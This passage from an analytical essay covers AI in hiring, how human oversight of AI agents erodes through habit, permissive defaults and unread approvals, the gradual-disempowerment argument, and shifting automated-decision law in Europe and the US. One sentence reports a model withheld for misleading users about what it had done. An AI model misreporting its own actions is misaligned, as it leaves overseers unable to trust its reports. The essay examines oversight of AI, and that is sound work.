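Eriksson and colleagues also found that people who had experienced a particular use of AI generally considered it more acceptable, even when an organisation was using it and they may not have had a choice. The correlations were modest, typically about 0.34 for personal uses and 0.21 for organisational ones. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports a similar pattern. Among daily users of AI, 34 percent had an unfavourable view of AI companies, compared with 76 percent of non-users. Experience may make people more accepting, but people who like AI also use it more. Overall opinion hasn't improved despite the rapid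 growth in use, which suggests that experience isn't the main influence.

### Do applicants act on their objections?

People's statements about hiring are a poor guide to what they will do. Two TechRadar articles, *Over half of firms are still holding off using AI for recruitment* and *'It would make me think twice about applying'*, report surveys by the recruitment firm Morgan McKinley and the careers company Careerminds. HR Grapevine's *'Making a bad system worse'* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* give figures from Greenhouse, which sells AI interviews.

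| Survey | People asked | Response to AI in hiring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2022 | US adults | Would not want to apply if AI helps decide | 66% |
| Greenhouse, via HR Grapevine | UK job seekers | Have left a hiring process because of an AI interview | 30% |
| Morgan McKinley | UK job seekers | Would be less likely to apply if AI assessed them | 28% |
| Careerminds | UK workers | Would probably or definitely withdraw over an AI interview | 11% |
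| Greenhouse, via TechCentral.ie | UK and Irish job seekers | Would refuse an AI interview outright | 8% |

The two Greenhouse figures are hard to reconcile. Someone might have abandoned one unappealing job because of an AI interview without refusing all such interviews, but a drop from 30 to 8 percent is large, and Greenhouse, which sells AI interviews, benefits from the lower figure. Still, far more people clearly dislike AI in hiring than would withdraw because of it. In the Careerminds survey, seven in ten were uncomfortable with an AI interview, but a third of all respondents would go ahead anyway, and another quarter said it would depend on the job or the salary.

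Experiments with real applicants have also had mixed results. Most of the Filipino applicants who could choose their interviewer picked the AI, but about three-quarters of the people invited to micro1's AI interview never completed it. The job, the format and the alternatives probably affect these decisions more than applicants' general views of AI do.

Applicants who go ahead haven't necessarily accepted the AI. One woman in Pew's 2022 survey said she would apply because she would need the job, adding, "It’s not like I have much of a choice." Others may not know that the employer uses AI. According to Greenhouse, 82 percent of UK candidates who had an AI interview weren't told about it beforehand. Continued applications are therefore very weak evidence that applicants think an employer's tool is fair.

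People may also apply their principles more strictly to an employer's AI than to their own. In a Harris poll for Ruth AI (2026), which sells AI career advice, 81 percent of US adults were comfortable with an AI agent handling some part of their job search, and 55 percent would let it apply for jobs. These attitudes can be consistent, since people control their own agent.

### The moral objection to IVF

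None of these surveys followed the same people long enough to see whether a principle lasts. Polls on in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, cover a longer period. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans thought IVF was "against God's will", as the journalist Robin Marantz Henig recounts in *Pandora's Baby* (2003). In 1978, the year the first IVF baby was born, more than half of Americans told Gallup they would use it if they were married and couldn't otherwise have children. In 2024, 82 percent told Gallup IVF was morally acceptable.

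The questions differ, so we can't calculate exactly how far opinion moved, but an objection that most people had expressed in religious terms clearly didn't last. Americans' red lines in 1969 would have been a poor predictor of what they later accepted.

One part of the objection to IVF has faded much less than the rest. In the same 2024 poll, only 49 percent thought it morally acceptable to destroy frozen IVF embryos. The birth of healthy babies did not resolve that concern, because it did not depend on whether IVF worked.

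IVF is also a favourable example for the view that objections fade. Friis and Riley point to genetically modified crops, nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research as beneficial technologies that moral and social objections held back. Couples also choose IVF for themselves, and their friends and relatives can see the children it produces. Rejected applicants did not choose the hiring tool and rarely see any benefit from it, so there is less reason to expect their objections to fade.

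If opinion on AI in hiring follows the same course as opinion on IVF, people may come to accept AI in general while still objecting to particular uses. Americans already distinguished between uses in 2022, when 41 percent opposed letting AI review job applications and 71 percent opposed letting it make the final hiring decision.

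## How does the line move when nobody decides to move it?

Suppose a company requires a recruiter to approve every rejection. In the first month, the recruiter reads each application before approving. A year later, the recruiter approves rejections fifty at a time. The policy is the same, but the company has moved from L3 to something close to L5.

The line moves through drift, a change in what AI decides in practice that nobody explicitly chose. Drift can happen while public opinion and the law stay the same, and each step usually looks reasonable to the person who takes it.

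### When checking stops paying

Checking an AI's work takes time, which is well spent only if it prevents enough damage:

review pays if s × p × L > C

Here p is the AI's error rate, s is the share of errors the reviewer catches, L is the loss from each error, and C is the cost of a check.

Suppose an AI agent pays a small firm's invoices. A wrong payment costs $400 to sort out, a check costs $4 (six minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour), and the employee catches half of the mistakes. Checking breaks even when 2 percent of payments are wrong, because 0.5 × 0.02 × $400 = $4. At an error rate of 5 percent, each $4 check saves $10 on average. At 1 percent it saves $2, so the firm should stop checking and accept an occasional mistake. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule and concludes that no single confidence threshold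 suits every task, because losses, costs and reviewers differ.

The rule works for invoices because the firm pays for both the check and the mistake. In hiring, the employer pays for the check, but most of the loss from a mistake falls on the applicant. If a tool wrongly rejects a good applicant, the employer usually hires someone nearly as good, so the error might cost it $50. The applicant loses perhaps a one-in-twenty chance of a job worth $10,000 more to them than their next best option, which is an expected loss of $500.

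| Whose loss counts | Loss per wrongful rejection | Error rate below which review stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's | $50 | 16% |
| The employer's and the applicant's | $550 | 1.5% |

If 5 percent of the 480 unread rejections were mistakes, checking them all would cost $1,920 and reinstate 12 applicants. The employer would gain $600 and those applicants $6,000, so an employer that considers only its own costs and gains drops the review too early.

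Only one person can get the job, so most of what the 12 gain, other applicants lose. The case for review therefore rests mainly on fairness to people who lost their chance through somebody else's mistake, rather than on making applicants better off as a group.

The employer also has to guess the error rate, and since it never learns how rejected applicants would have done, it can easily believe a tool makes fewer mistakes than it does. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the effect of such overconfidence. In one example, a reviewer needs five minutes on average to find an error, and each missed error takes ten hours to deal with later. A reviewer who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per task on checking and repairs, but loses about 33 minutes overall once somebody has dealt with the extra errors. Thinking the AI errs ten times as often as it does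 wastes only about seven minutes.

Lijo also tested this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs against company filings. When Lijo understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of each brief's nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs instead of none. People may behave differently, but they have the same incentive to check less.

The pressure to stop checking is probably stronger in screening than in most office work. *The Checking Problem* (2026) distinguishes tasks where checking takes much less effort than doing the work, such as extracting figures from a document, from tasks where it takes nearly as much effort as deciding. To check a rejection properly, a recruiter has to read the application, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid.

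### Approving by habit

The best data on how people's supervision changes come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which until recently asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions.

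Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. (A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.) Anthropic takes this as evidence that experienced users supervise differently rather than less, by watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible for many of them. But interruptions are an imperfect measure of supervision, since 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and others because the user already had enough help. Most people who reach 750 sessions also like the tool, so some may have been more trusting from the start.

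Anthropic's later figures are more worrying. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers stopped it, while an automatic check stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

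The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic benefits commercially if customers stop approving each step. However, the testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Low stakes can't easily explain that decline, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

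Users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans for a whole piece of work, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people probably also pay more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. A recruiter may likewise think harder about where to set a cut-off than about each of 480 approvals.

### Permissions that stretch

Claude Code users can also give standing permission for certain commands. By June 2026, about half of active users of its command-line version had written at least one such rule, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. One common rule lets the agent run any Python program. A user might add it so that the agent can run one harmless test, but a Python program can also delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as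 allowing every command.

The user chose the rule but probably not everything it permits. A parent who lets an agent "use my card for school things" may likewise discover that the permission covers a $600 ski trip.

Employers can start using a hiring tool for decisions it was never approved for, even if the software doesn't change. Suppose a supplier tests a score on call-centre applicants and recommends it only for deciding whose application to read first. The recruiter's screen shows the score but not the recommendation. A year later, a manager uses the score to reject applicants for sales jobs. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, uses the term "qualification attrition" for the way assumptions and doubts disappear as an analysis passes from one person or system to the next, even if each does its own part competently. Hill offers a theory rather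 than measurements, but the problem will be familiar to anyone who has seen a cautious report reduced to a single number on a slide.

### More applications than anyone can read

Recruiters process about 291 applications per hire, up from about 100 in early 2021, according to data from the recruiting firm Ashby in Axios (2026). At three minutes each, reading them all would take about 14.5 hours per hire instead of five. Fortune (2026) reports that the average job advertised through Greenhouse attracts about 254 applicants and applications per recruiter have risen by 412 percent. Cheap software that applies for jobs automatically is part of the reason. A weak job market would also produce more applications per vacancy, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause.

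Recruiters also learn less from each application than they used to. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) found that before language models became available, employers strongly preferred workers who customised their applications, but afterwards they did not. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer replied fell by 52 percent, and employers paid more attention to work histories.

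*Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) describes a model in which employers give more weight to experience as written applications become less informative. As a result, they may reject inexperienced people who would have been good matches. In the model, a fairly cheap extra test can give these applicants another chance.

An employer that has to get through 291 applications by Friday may use a filter without ever considering whether AI should choose its staff. Axios reports that only 21 percent of recruiters were very confident that their systems weren't removing qualified people, which suggests that many recruiters use these filters despite doubts.

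Hiring more recruiters may not help for long. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) shows that if the workload grows by a steady percentage each year and the number of reviewers grows by a steady amount, the workload eventually exceeds what they can review. Ashby's figures imply growth of about 21 percent a year. At that rate, an employer that doubled its recruiting staff would have the same workload per recruiter as before in about three and a half years.

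Naito's model is theoretical and concerns fields such as patents and peer review, and applications may not keep growing at the same rate. But there is evidence that reviewers do worse work when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less likely to be valid.

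Institutions can also limit how much they accept. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, responded to a surge in submissions by limiting each person to two a month. An employer could similarly have a recruiter read 100 applications chosen at random. The other applicants would be rejected by chance, which most would dislike, but a person would make the remaining decisions.

### Defaults and competition

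OpenAI's Dots are agents that keep working on a person's tasks between conversations. When Dots launched in September 2026, companies on the Enterprise plan got them only if an administrator switched them on, according to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces Dots*. In November, OpenAI gave administrators two weeks' notice that Dots would be available by default unless they opted out (announcement reproduced in Releasebot's *ChatGPT Enterprise/EDU Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). An administrator who did nothing either time would have kept Dots out of the company at first and then let them in.

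OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that users will approve every purchase and that Dots will check before important actions. The same update makes Dots less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. That will save people some annoyance, but the software must judge how far an earlier permission extends.

In August 2026 Anthropic also changed a default when it began replacing most manual approvals in Claude Code with the automatic check, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Under the old default, it took hundreds of sessions for the share of sessions with no manual approvals to double, but a new default can move most new sessions from L3 to L4 in a day. Anthropic made this choice openly, published its evidence and let users switch back, so the company itself didn't drift, but a user who never looks at the settings has still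 crossed the decision boundary without choosing to.

Competition gives suppliers a reason to set such defaults. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* describes a race to sell agents that need little supervision and reports that Meta's agent drew millions of downloads in September. Customers compete too. Anthropic says that business users of its automatic check complete about 25 percent more code changes, although the most eager adopters may already have been more productive. A manager who keeps manual approval may have to explain why the team is slower.

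Recruiters face similar pressure. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, but employers did track how fast recruiters worked. If an employer measures only speed, recruiters will spend less time on review.

There is little direct evidence that competition makes employers drop review, and competition doesn't override every other concern. The day before launching Dots, OpenAI shelved a more powerful model because the model was too prone to mislead users about what it had done.

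### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer who relies on AI may gradually become worse at noticing its mistakes. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, which looked at four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In the three months before the clinics introduced AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

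Such a fast decline is surprising because the doctors were experienced. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign patients to AI-assisted examinations, so the patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were just less attentive without the AI.

The evidence on office work is weaker. A 2025 survey linked knowledge workers' confidence in generative AI to how much critical thinking they reported, but Hill notes that it doesn't establish that AI caused any decline. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find almost no systematic research on whether repeatedly delegating decisions to language models makes people less able to think for themselves. A recruiter who reads only the top 20 applications gets no practice spotting a good one that looks weak, but nobody seems to have measured whether recruiters lose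 this ability.

In the cost model, drift could reinforce itself if people lose skill at checking the AI's work. Suppose the employee who checks invoices becomes less skilled and catches a quarter of the mistakes instead of half. Checking is then worth its cost only when the agent's error rate is above 4 percent, rather than 2 percent. The firm can now justify dropping its checks on an agent that gets 3 percent of payments wrong, even though the agent is no better than before.

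### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to society as a whole. It argues that people could lose control of their future without any AI rebelling or seizing power:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
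2. As AI becomes cheaper or better at these roles, competition encourages institutions to replace people one task at a time.
3. Institutions that depend less on people have less reason to consider their interests, and people have less power to object.
4. Changes in one area make resistance harder in others. For example, companies that earn most of their income from AI can use it to influence the laws that govern them.

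Hiring illustrates the second and third steps on a small scale. An employer that needs a lot of staff has a reason to treat applicants well. If AI does much of the work, the employer needs fewer applicants and loses less by treating them badly. If AI also does the screening, there may be no recruiter left at the company to notice when something is wrong.

The third step is probably the weakest. Retired people contribute little labour, but governments in many countries treat them generously, partly because they vote. Legal rights and property ownership could similarly protect people once their work loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that voters and owners also rely on institutions that AI is changing, and that nobody has tested these protections in a society where most people are economically unnecessary. Both points seem reasonable, and the evidence on coding agents and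 recruiters can't settle the disagreement.

Another reply is that much of what looks like drift is justified learning. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. As the tool improved, it made sense for people to intervene less. And if an automatic check catches 89 percent of dangerous commands while people catch 13.6 percent, insisting on human approval makes the work less safe. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who worry about people delegating their judgment, acknowledge that AI advice can improve poor decisions and help people who can't afford an expert.

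This reply is convincing for errands and for much coding, where the user soon sees whether the agent did what they wanted. It is much less convincing for screening, where employers get little feedback. It also doesn't fully answer Kulveit and colleagues, who accept that each replacement may be sensible for whoever makes it but are concerned about the combined effect. Similarly, ten employers can each improve their hiring by adopting the same tool and together shut out the same 100 applicants.

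### Decisions that people took back

People do sometimes stop using an automated system after it fails. When the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set grades. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so an excellent student at a school with a poor record could be graded too low. Nearly 40 percent of A-level grades, which universities use to select students, were lower than teachers had recommended. Students protested in the streets, and four days after the results came out, the government let them have their teachers' grades instead.

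Australia took far longer to abandon Robodebt, the welfare system that Vredenburgh criticised. The government began using it widely in 2016, and people complained almost immediately that they didn't owe the money. In late 2019, the government finally conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of people.

Both governments had chosen their systems deliberately, so neither was a case of drift, but they suggest when people can undo a bad use of automation. England's students all got their results on the same morning, and they had a teacher's assessment to compare them with and classmates with the same complaint. Robodebt sent letters to people one at a time, and many of them assumed the mistake was their own. Rejected job applicants are in an even worse position, because they often don't know that a tool was involved, what a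 recruiter would have decided or who else the tool rejected. A quick reversal like England's is therefore unlikely if a screening tool fails.

A reversal doesn't necessarily improve accuracy either. Teachers graded so generously that a far larger share of students got top marks than in earlier years.

### How to tell drift from learning

Relaxing supervision of an AI, as when a recruiter stops reading rejected applications, can be either drift or learning. It is learning if the people who relaxed supervision had evidence that this was safe and would tighten it again if the evidence changed.

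Lijo gives a rule for how much evidence is enough. To be 95 percent confident that an error rate is below a threshold, you need to check a number of cases equal to about 3 divided by the threshold and find no mistakes. That is about 150 invoices for the firm with a 2 percent threshold, and about 200 rejections for an employer whose threshold is 1.5 percent because it counts applicants' losses. These checks must be more thorough than ordinary review, because a reviewer who misses half of the mistakes will mark many faulty cases as correct.

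By this standard, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were mostly drifting. Fifty harmless requests in a row are some evidence that an agent is safe, but they show only that the share of its requests that are dangerous is likely below about 6 percent. That is hardly enough evidence to justify approving a dangerous command without reading it.

The timing of a change can also be informative, though less so. Anthropic found that Claude Code's longest uninterrupted turns grew smoothly between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If people trusted agents more only because the agents had improved, we might expect the length of these turns to jump with each new model. People may have been learning what the existing models could do, or just getting used to them, and the data fit both explanations.

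A company that has learned when to trust its AI tool will resume checking the tool's output after a software update, or when the company starts hiring for a different kind of job. If nobody would notice that the AI had got worse or the task had changed, or nobody has time to respond, the company is relying on habit.

Few screening tools would pass the 200-rejection test. A tool with a validity of 0.4 that shortlists 50 of 500 applicants leaves out 37 of the best 50. If all 37 deserved a place, about 8 percent of its 450 rejections are mistakes. That is well above the 1.5 percent at which review is worthwhile when applicants' losses are counted, but well below the 16 percent at which it is worthwhile for the employer alone. An employer that knew exactly how often its tool was wrong could therefore still stop checking its rejections.

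## How have lawmakers moved the line, and why?

Legislatures have to vote to move the line and usually give reasons, while an employer can stop checking an AI's rejections of job applicants without telling anyone. The reasons lawmakers have given since 1978 show whether they moved the line because AI had improved.

### From a French ban to a European right

In 1974 the newspaper Le Monde revealed that the French government planned to link its files on every citizen through a single identification number. The outcry led to France's data protection law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing any judgment of a person's behaviour on an automated profile. Public authorities and private companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision. People could also find out and challenge the reasoning behind automated results used against them.

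French lawmakers in 1978 were worried about what governments and companies might do with so much information about people. They were not reacting to a high error rate, since few employers had software that could assess an applicant.

The EU extended a version of the French rule to all its members in its 1995 Data Protection Directive, but let a machine decide alone in connection with a contract, or where another law authorised it, subject to safeguards such as a chance for the person to put their case. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had explained in 1992 that a computer's output looks so objective that officials may give it too much weight. This describes automation bias, but the rule arguably didn't apply to an official who agreed with the computer every time.

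The GDPR replaced the directive in 2018. It loosened the rules by adding explicit consent as a third exception, but also gave people a right to have a person intervene. The wording, a right "not to be subject to" automated decisions, left some doubt about whether companies had to avoid such decisions or only stop when somebody objected. EU regulators read the wording as a ban, and so did the Court of Justice in the SCHUFA case.

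In the same year, France let its public authorities make more decisions by algorithm alone, provided they could explain them. The Constitutional Council accepted this but barred authorities from relying solely on algorithms that can change their own rules without the authority's control. That limit depends on whether officials understand the system, so making the system more accurate would not remove it. France also kept its stricter rule for courts, which has stayed in place through several generations of technology.

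### Britain allows more automation

In 2021 a British government task force recommended abolishing the UK version of the GDPR's Article 22 to make AI cheaper for businesses to use. Most people who answered the government's consultation opposed the idea, and ministers decided to rewrite the article instead. A Conservative bill to do this ran out of time before the 2024 election, and the Labour government passed a similar change in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

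The act replaced a general ban on automated decisions with permission subject to safeguards, but kept the ban for most decisions that use sensitive data. Ministers promoted it mainly as a way to improve public services and help the economy grow. They estimated that it would add £10 billion to the economy over ten years, but that figure covers many measures unrelated to automated decisions.

Britain had limited room to loosen its rules, because companies can send personal data freely from the EU to Britain only while the Commission considers British protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. The Commission renewed that approval in December 2025, after the act had passed, so it evidently did not consider the new rule on automated decisions reason enough to refuse.

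### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also moved to change the European rule, proposing a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws called the Digital Omnibus. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) traces the package to a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

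The proposed Article 22 would specify when companies may make solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

The new structure might change less than EDRi fears. A prohibition with exceptions allows the same decisions as a permission with matching conditions, and the Commission kept all three existing conditions. The difference would matter mostly in doubtful cases, because courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly.

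The change to the contract condition matters more for hiring. At present, an employer with 500 applications would struggle to show that automated screening is necessary, because a recruiter could read them all. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could make the decision would no longer count against the employer. It is hard to see when automated screening would then be unnecessary. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) says that companies should use the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but this compares the tool with other software rather than with a recruiter.

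The Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member countries, resisted part of this. Its first draft, in February 2026, dropped the new structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from April, the revised text keeps the prohibition with limited exceptions. But a recital, a paragraph of the preamble, says that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could also make it. Recitals guide courts but are not binding on their own. The governments therefore rejected the change that alarmed campaigners most and kept a weaker version of the one that would help an employer with 500 applications.

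The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Summaries by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, and by White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describe changes to the rules on cookies, research and AI training but do not mention Article 22. The long list of GDPR simplifications in the Council of the EU's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), also omits it. This suggests that the governments kept the structure of Article 22, though the final wording on contracts may differ from April's.

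Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has a position, and it still had none in late November, according to Legal 500's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). According to the privacy group noyb, cited in The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026), most members of the centre-right European People's Party tend to favour looser digital rules, centre-left members want to keep the current ones, and far-right groups increasingly oppose the proposals. These views concern the whole package, so they are only a rough guide to how members would vote on Article 22.

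| Rule | When a machine may make a significant decision alone |
|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Not if the decision judges a person's behaviour from an automated profile |
| EU directive, 1995 | For a contract, or if another law authorises it |
| GDPR, since 2018 | The same, or with explicit consent |
| Commission's proposal, 2025 | The same three cases, and a contract can justify it even if a person could decide |
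| Council's draft, April 2026 | As in the GDPR, with the point about contracts in the preamble |
| Britain, since February 2026 | Generally, with safeguards, but rarely if it uses sensitive data |

### Colorado drops the duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed the state's first AI act in May 2024, though he worried that it would hold back the technology industry and said he would prefer a national law. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the act's start from February to June 2026 without changing what it required. In May 2026 it repealed the act and passed SB 26-189 instead.

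| Employer's duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a programme to manage the tool's risks | Yes | No |
| Assess the tool's impact every year | Yes | No |
| Tell applicants about the tool and explain a rejection | Yes | Yes |
| Offer a human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |

Both acts allowed AI to make decisions. The 2024 act required most employers to look for discrimination themselves, while the 2026 act relies more on rejected applicants to ask questions. This is a serious loss, because an older applicant can ask for an explanation and a review without learning that the tool rejects too many older people. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone must first find evidence of discrimination.

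PPC Land (2026), a news site about digital marketing, gives a timeline that helps to show who pressed for the change:

- In March 2026 a working group convened by Polis proposed removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.
- On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing among other things that it violated free speech.
- On 24 April the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side.
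- On 27 April a federal court barred the state from enforcing the act for the time being.
- On 1 May legislators introduced the replacement, and on 9 May it passed the House by 57 votes to 6.

The governor's working group had proposed dropping the duty before the lawsuit, so the lawsuit can't have been the original reason. The lawsuit probably made legislators more willing to agree, but they were also short of time because the old act was due to take effect on 30 June. The legal arguments concerned the rights of AI companies and the limits of state power, not whether AI had become less likely to discriminate.

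The 2024 act never took effect, so legislators also had no evidence of what it would have cost employers or whether it would have helped applicants. They replaced it, but xAI is still fighting the new act in court.

### California's second attempt

California moved in the opposite direction, though not as far as supporters of its first bill had wanted. The legislature passed that bill, SB 7, an earlier "No Robo Bosses Act", in 2025. Like the current law, it would have required a person to review dismissals that relied mainly on software, but it would also have made employers notify workers and job applicants about a wide range of automated tools.

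California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. In his veto message, he shared the concern about harm to workers but objected that the bill would have required notices even for innocuous tools and restricted employers too broadly. He also wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations worked before adding to them.

SB 947, which Newsom signed in September 2026, keeps the human check on discipline and dismissal but does not cover hiring. Newsom's objection to the notices was reasonable for tools that only arrange shifts or sort email. But applicants lost a notice about software that might reject them, which is not a harmless use. Starting in January 2027, the privacy regulations will require a similar notice, but only from fairly large businesses.

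The law covers firing and not hiring, more likely because of politics than because of the known problems with AI in employment. Unions campaigned for the first bill, and they represent people who already have jobs, while rejected applicants have no comparable organisation. The National Law Review describes SB 947 as a response to growing concern about employers' reliance on AI, but its two examples of biased or allegedly biased software, a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned and the Workday lawsuit, both concern applicants.

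### Sixteen more months for hiring tools

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including most hiring software, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. If an employer has one vacancy a month and rejects 480 applications unread each time, it will reject about 7,700 people this way during the 16-month delay. Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect them.

The Commission wanted the duties to begin once technical standards and other compliance tools were available, with a delay of up to 16 months, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* (2026). It did not justify the delay by arguing that hiring software had become safer. Waiting for the standards is sensible, because a company can't easily show that its software meets an unfinished standard.

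Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026) explains that the Parliament and the Council both rejected the conditional start and chose fixed dates. For hiring tools, they chose the longest delay the Commission had proposed. A fixed date lets companies know when to be ready and removes the incentive to delay the standards in order to delay the duties. But applicants will have to wait until December 2027 for the duties to apply, even if the standards are ready much sooner.

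In the same amendment, negotiators also added a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The ban followed public anger in early 2026 at fake sexual images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Better image quality would only worsen the harm, so it would be unreasonable to expect this line to move as the technology improves.

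### Federal pressure on the states

In the United States, some of the pressure to loosen state AI laws comes from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. In the order, he criticised Colorado's 2024 act, arguing that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI to produce false results.

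A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needed Congress or the courts to do that. When it intervened in xAI's case, it was the first time the federal government had joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, according to PPC Land.

The administration argues that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Doing so is costly for a supplier that sells the same hiring tool in every state. But that is a better argument for a single national standard than for no rules, and the 2025 moratorium would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national standard for hiring tools.

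Federal pressure seems to have had limited success. After the order, Connecticut passed its AI law and California passed SB 947. Colorado dropped the duty that the order criticized, but its governor had also wanted changes.

### Did lawmakers have evidence that AI had improved?

None of the official reasons for these changes was evidence that AI had become better at choosing employees. Some good evidence about hiring existed by 2025, including the large trial of AI interviewers in the Philippines. But human recruiters made the hiring decisions in that trial, so it did not show that machines could safely reject applicants alone.

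Many European governments complained about the absence of an impact assessment, an official study of a proposal's likely effects, according to the Council's June note. Their complaints mainly concerned the definition of personal data and the rules on cookies, but the Commission's proposal on Article 22 lacked an assessment too. The Commission maintains that the package is not meant to weaken protection, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Even if that is the intention, removing a reason automated screening is currently unlawful weakens protection for some applicants.

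Lawmakers can have good reasons to relax a rule even if AI has not improved. They might find that the rule costs too much or that nobody understands it. It may also have been too strict from the beginning. For example, it is hard to defend a rule that bars a fairly accurate tool but lets a recruiter skim each application for a few seconds.

Cost is the best explanation for the changes in Britain and the EU. If the law lets software reject the 480 applicants, the employer doesn't have to pay anyone to read their applications. But the Commission's €5 billion estimate covers only what businesses save in administration, without subtracting what good applicants lose when nobody corrects a mistake.

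Competition between countries makes such savings more attractive to governments. Draghi's report persuaded many European politicians that regulation was holding their companies back, and British ministers wanted an advantage from leaving the EU. It is much less clear that a looser rule on automated decisions attracts investment. Recruitment is a small part of most companies' costs, and an employer in Lyon can't avoid French law by buying its software from London.

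Lobbying and cost are hard to separate as reasons, because companies lobby against rules that cost them money. Lobbying clearly mattered in Colorado, though legislators might have weakened the act without it. Unclear definitions were also a problem in several places. For example, an employer can't easily tell whether screening is "necessary" for a contract. But lawmakers can clarify a rule without relaxing it, as Colorado did in its November 2026 rules, which explained what counts as material influence and made the test stricter.

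Public harm, or the fear of it, best explains the moves in the other direction. The French outcry of 1974 and the anger about fake sexual images both led to prohibitions. In each case people could easily see what had happened or what the government was planning. Rejected applicants can rarely see what a hiring tool did, so a bad one is unlikely to cause a scandal that leads to a ban.

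## Should the line be fixed or open to revision?

Lawmakers have mostly moved the line for reasons unrelated to how well AI works. One response is to make the line hard to move. Another is to expect changes and decide in advance what evidence would justify them.

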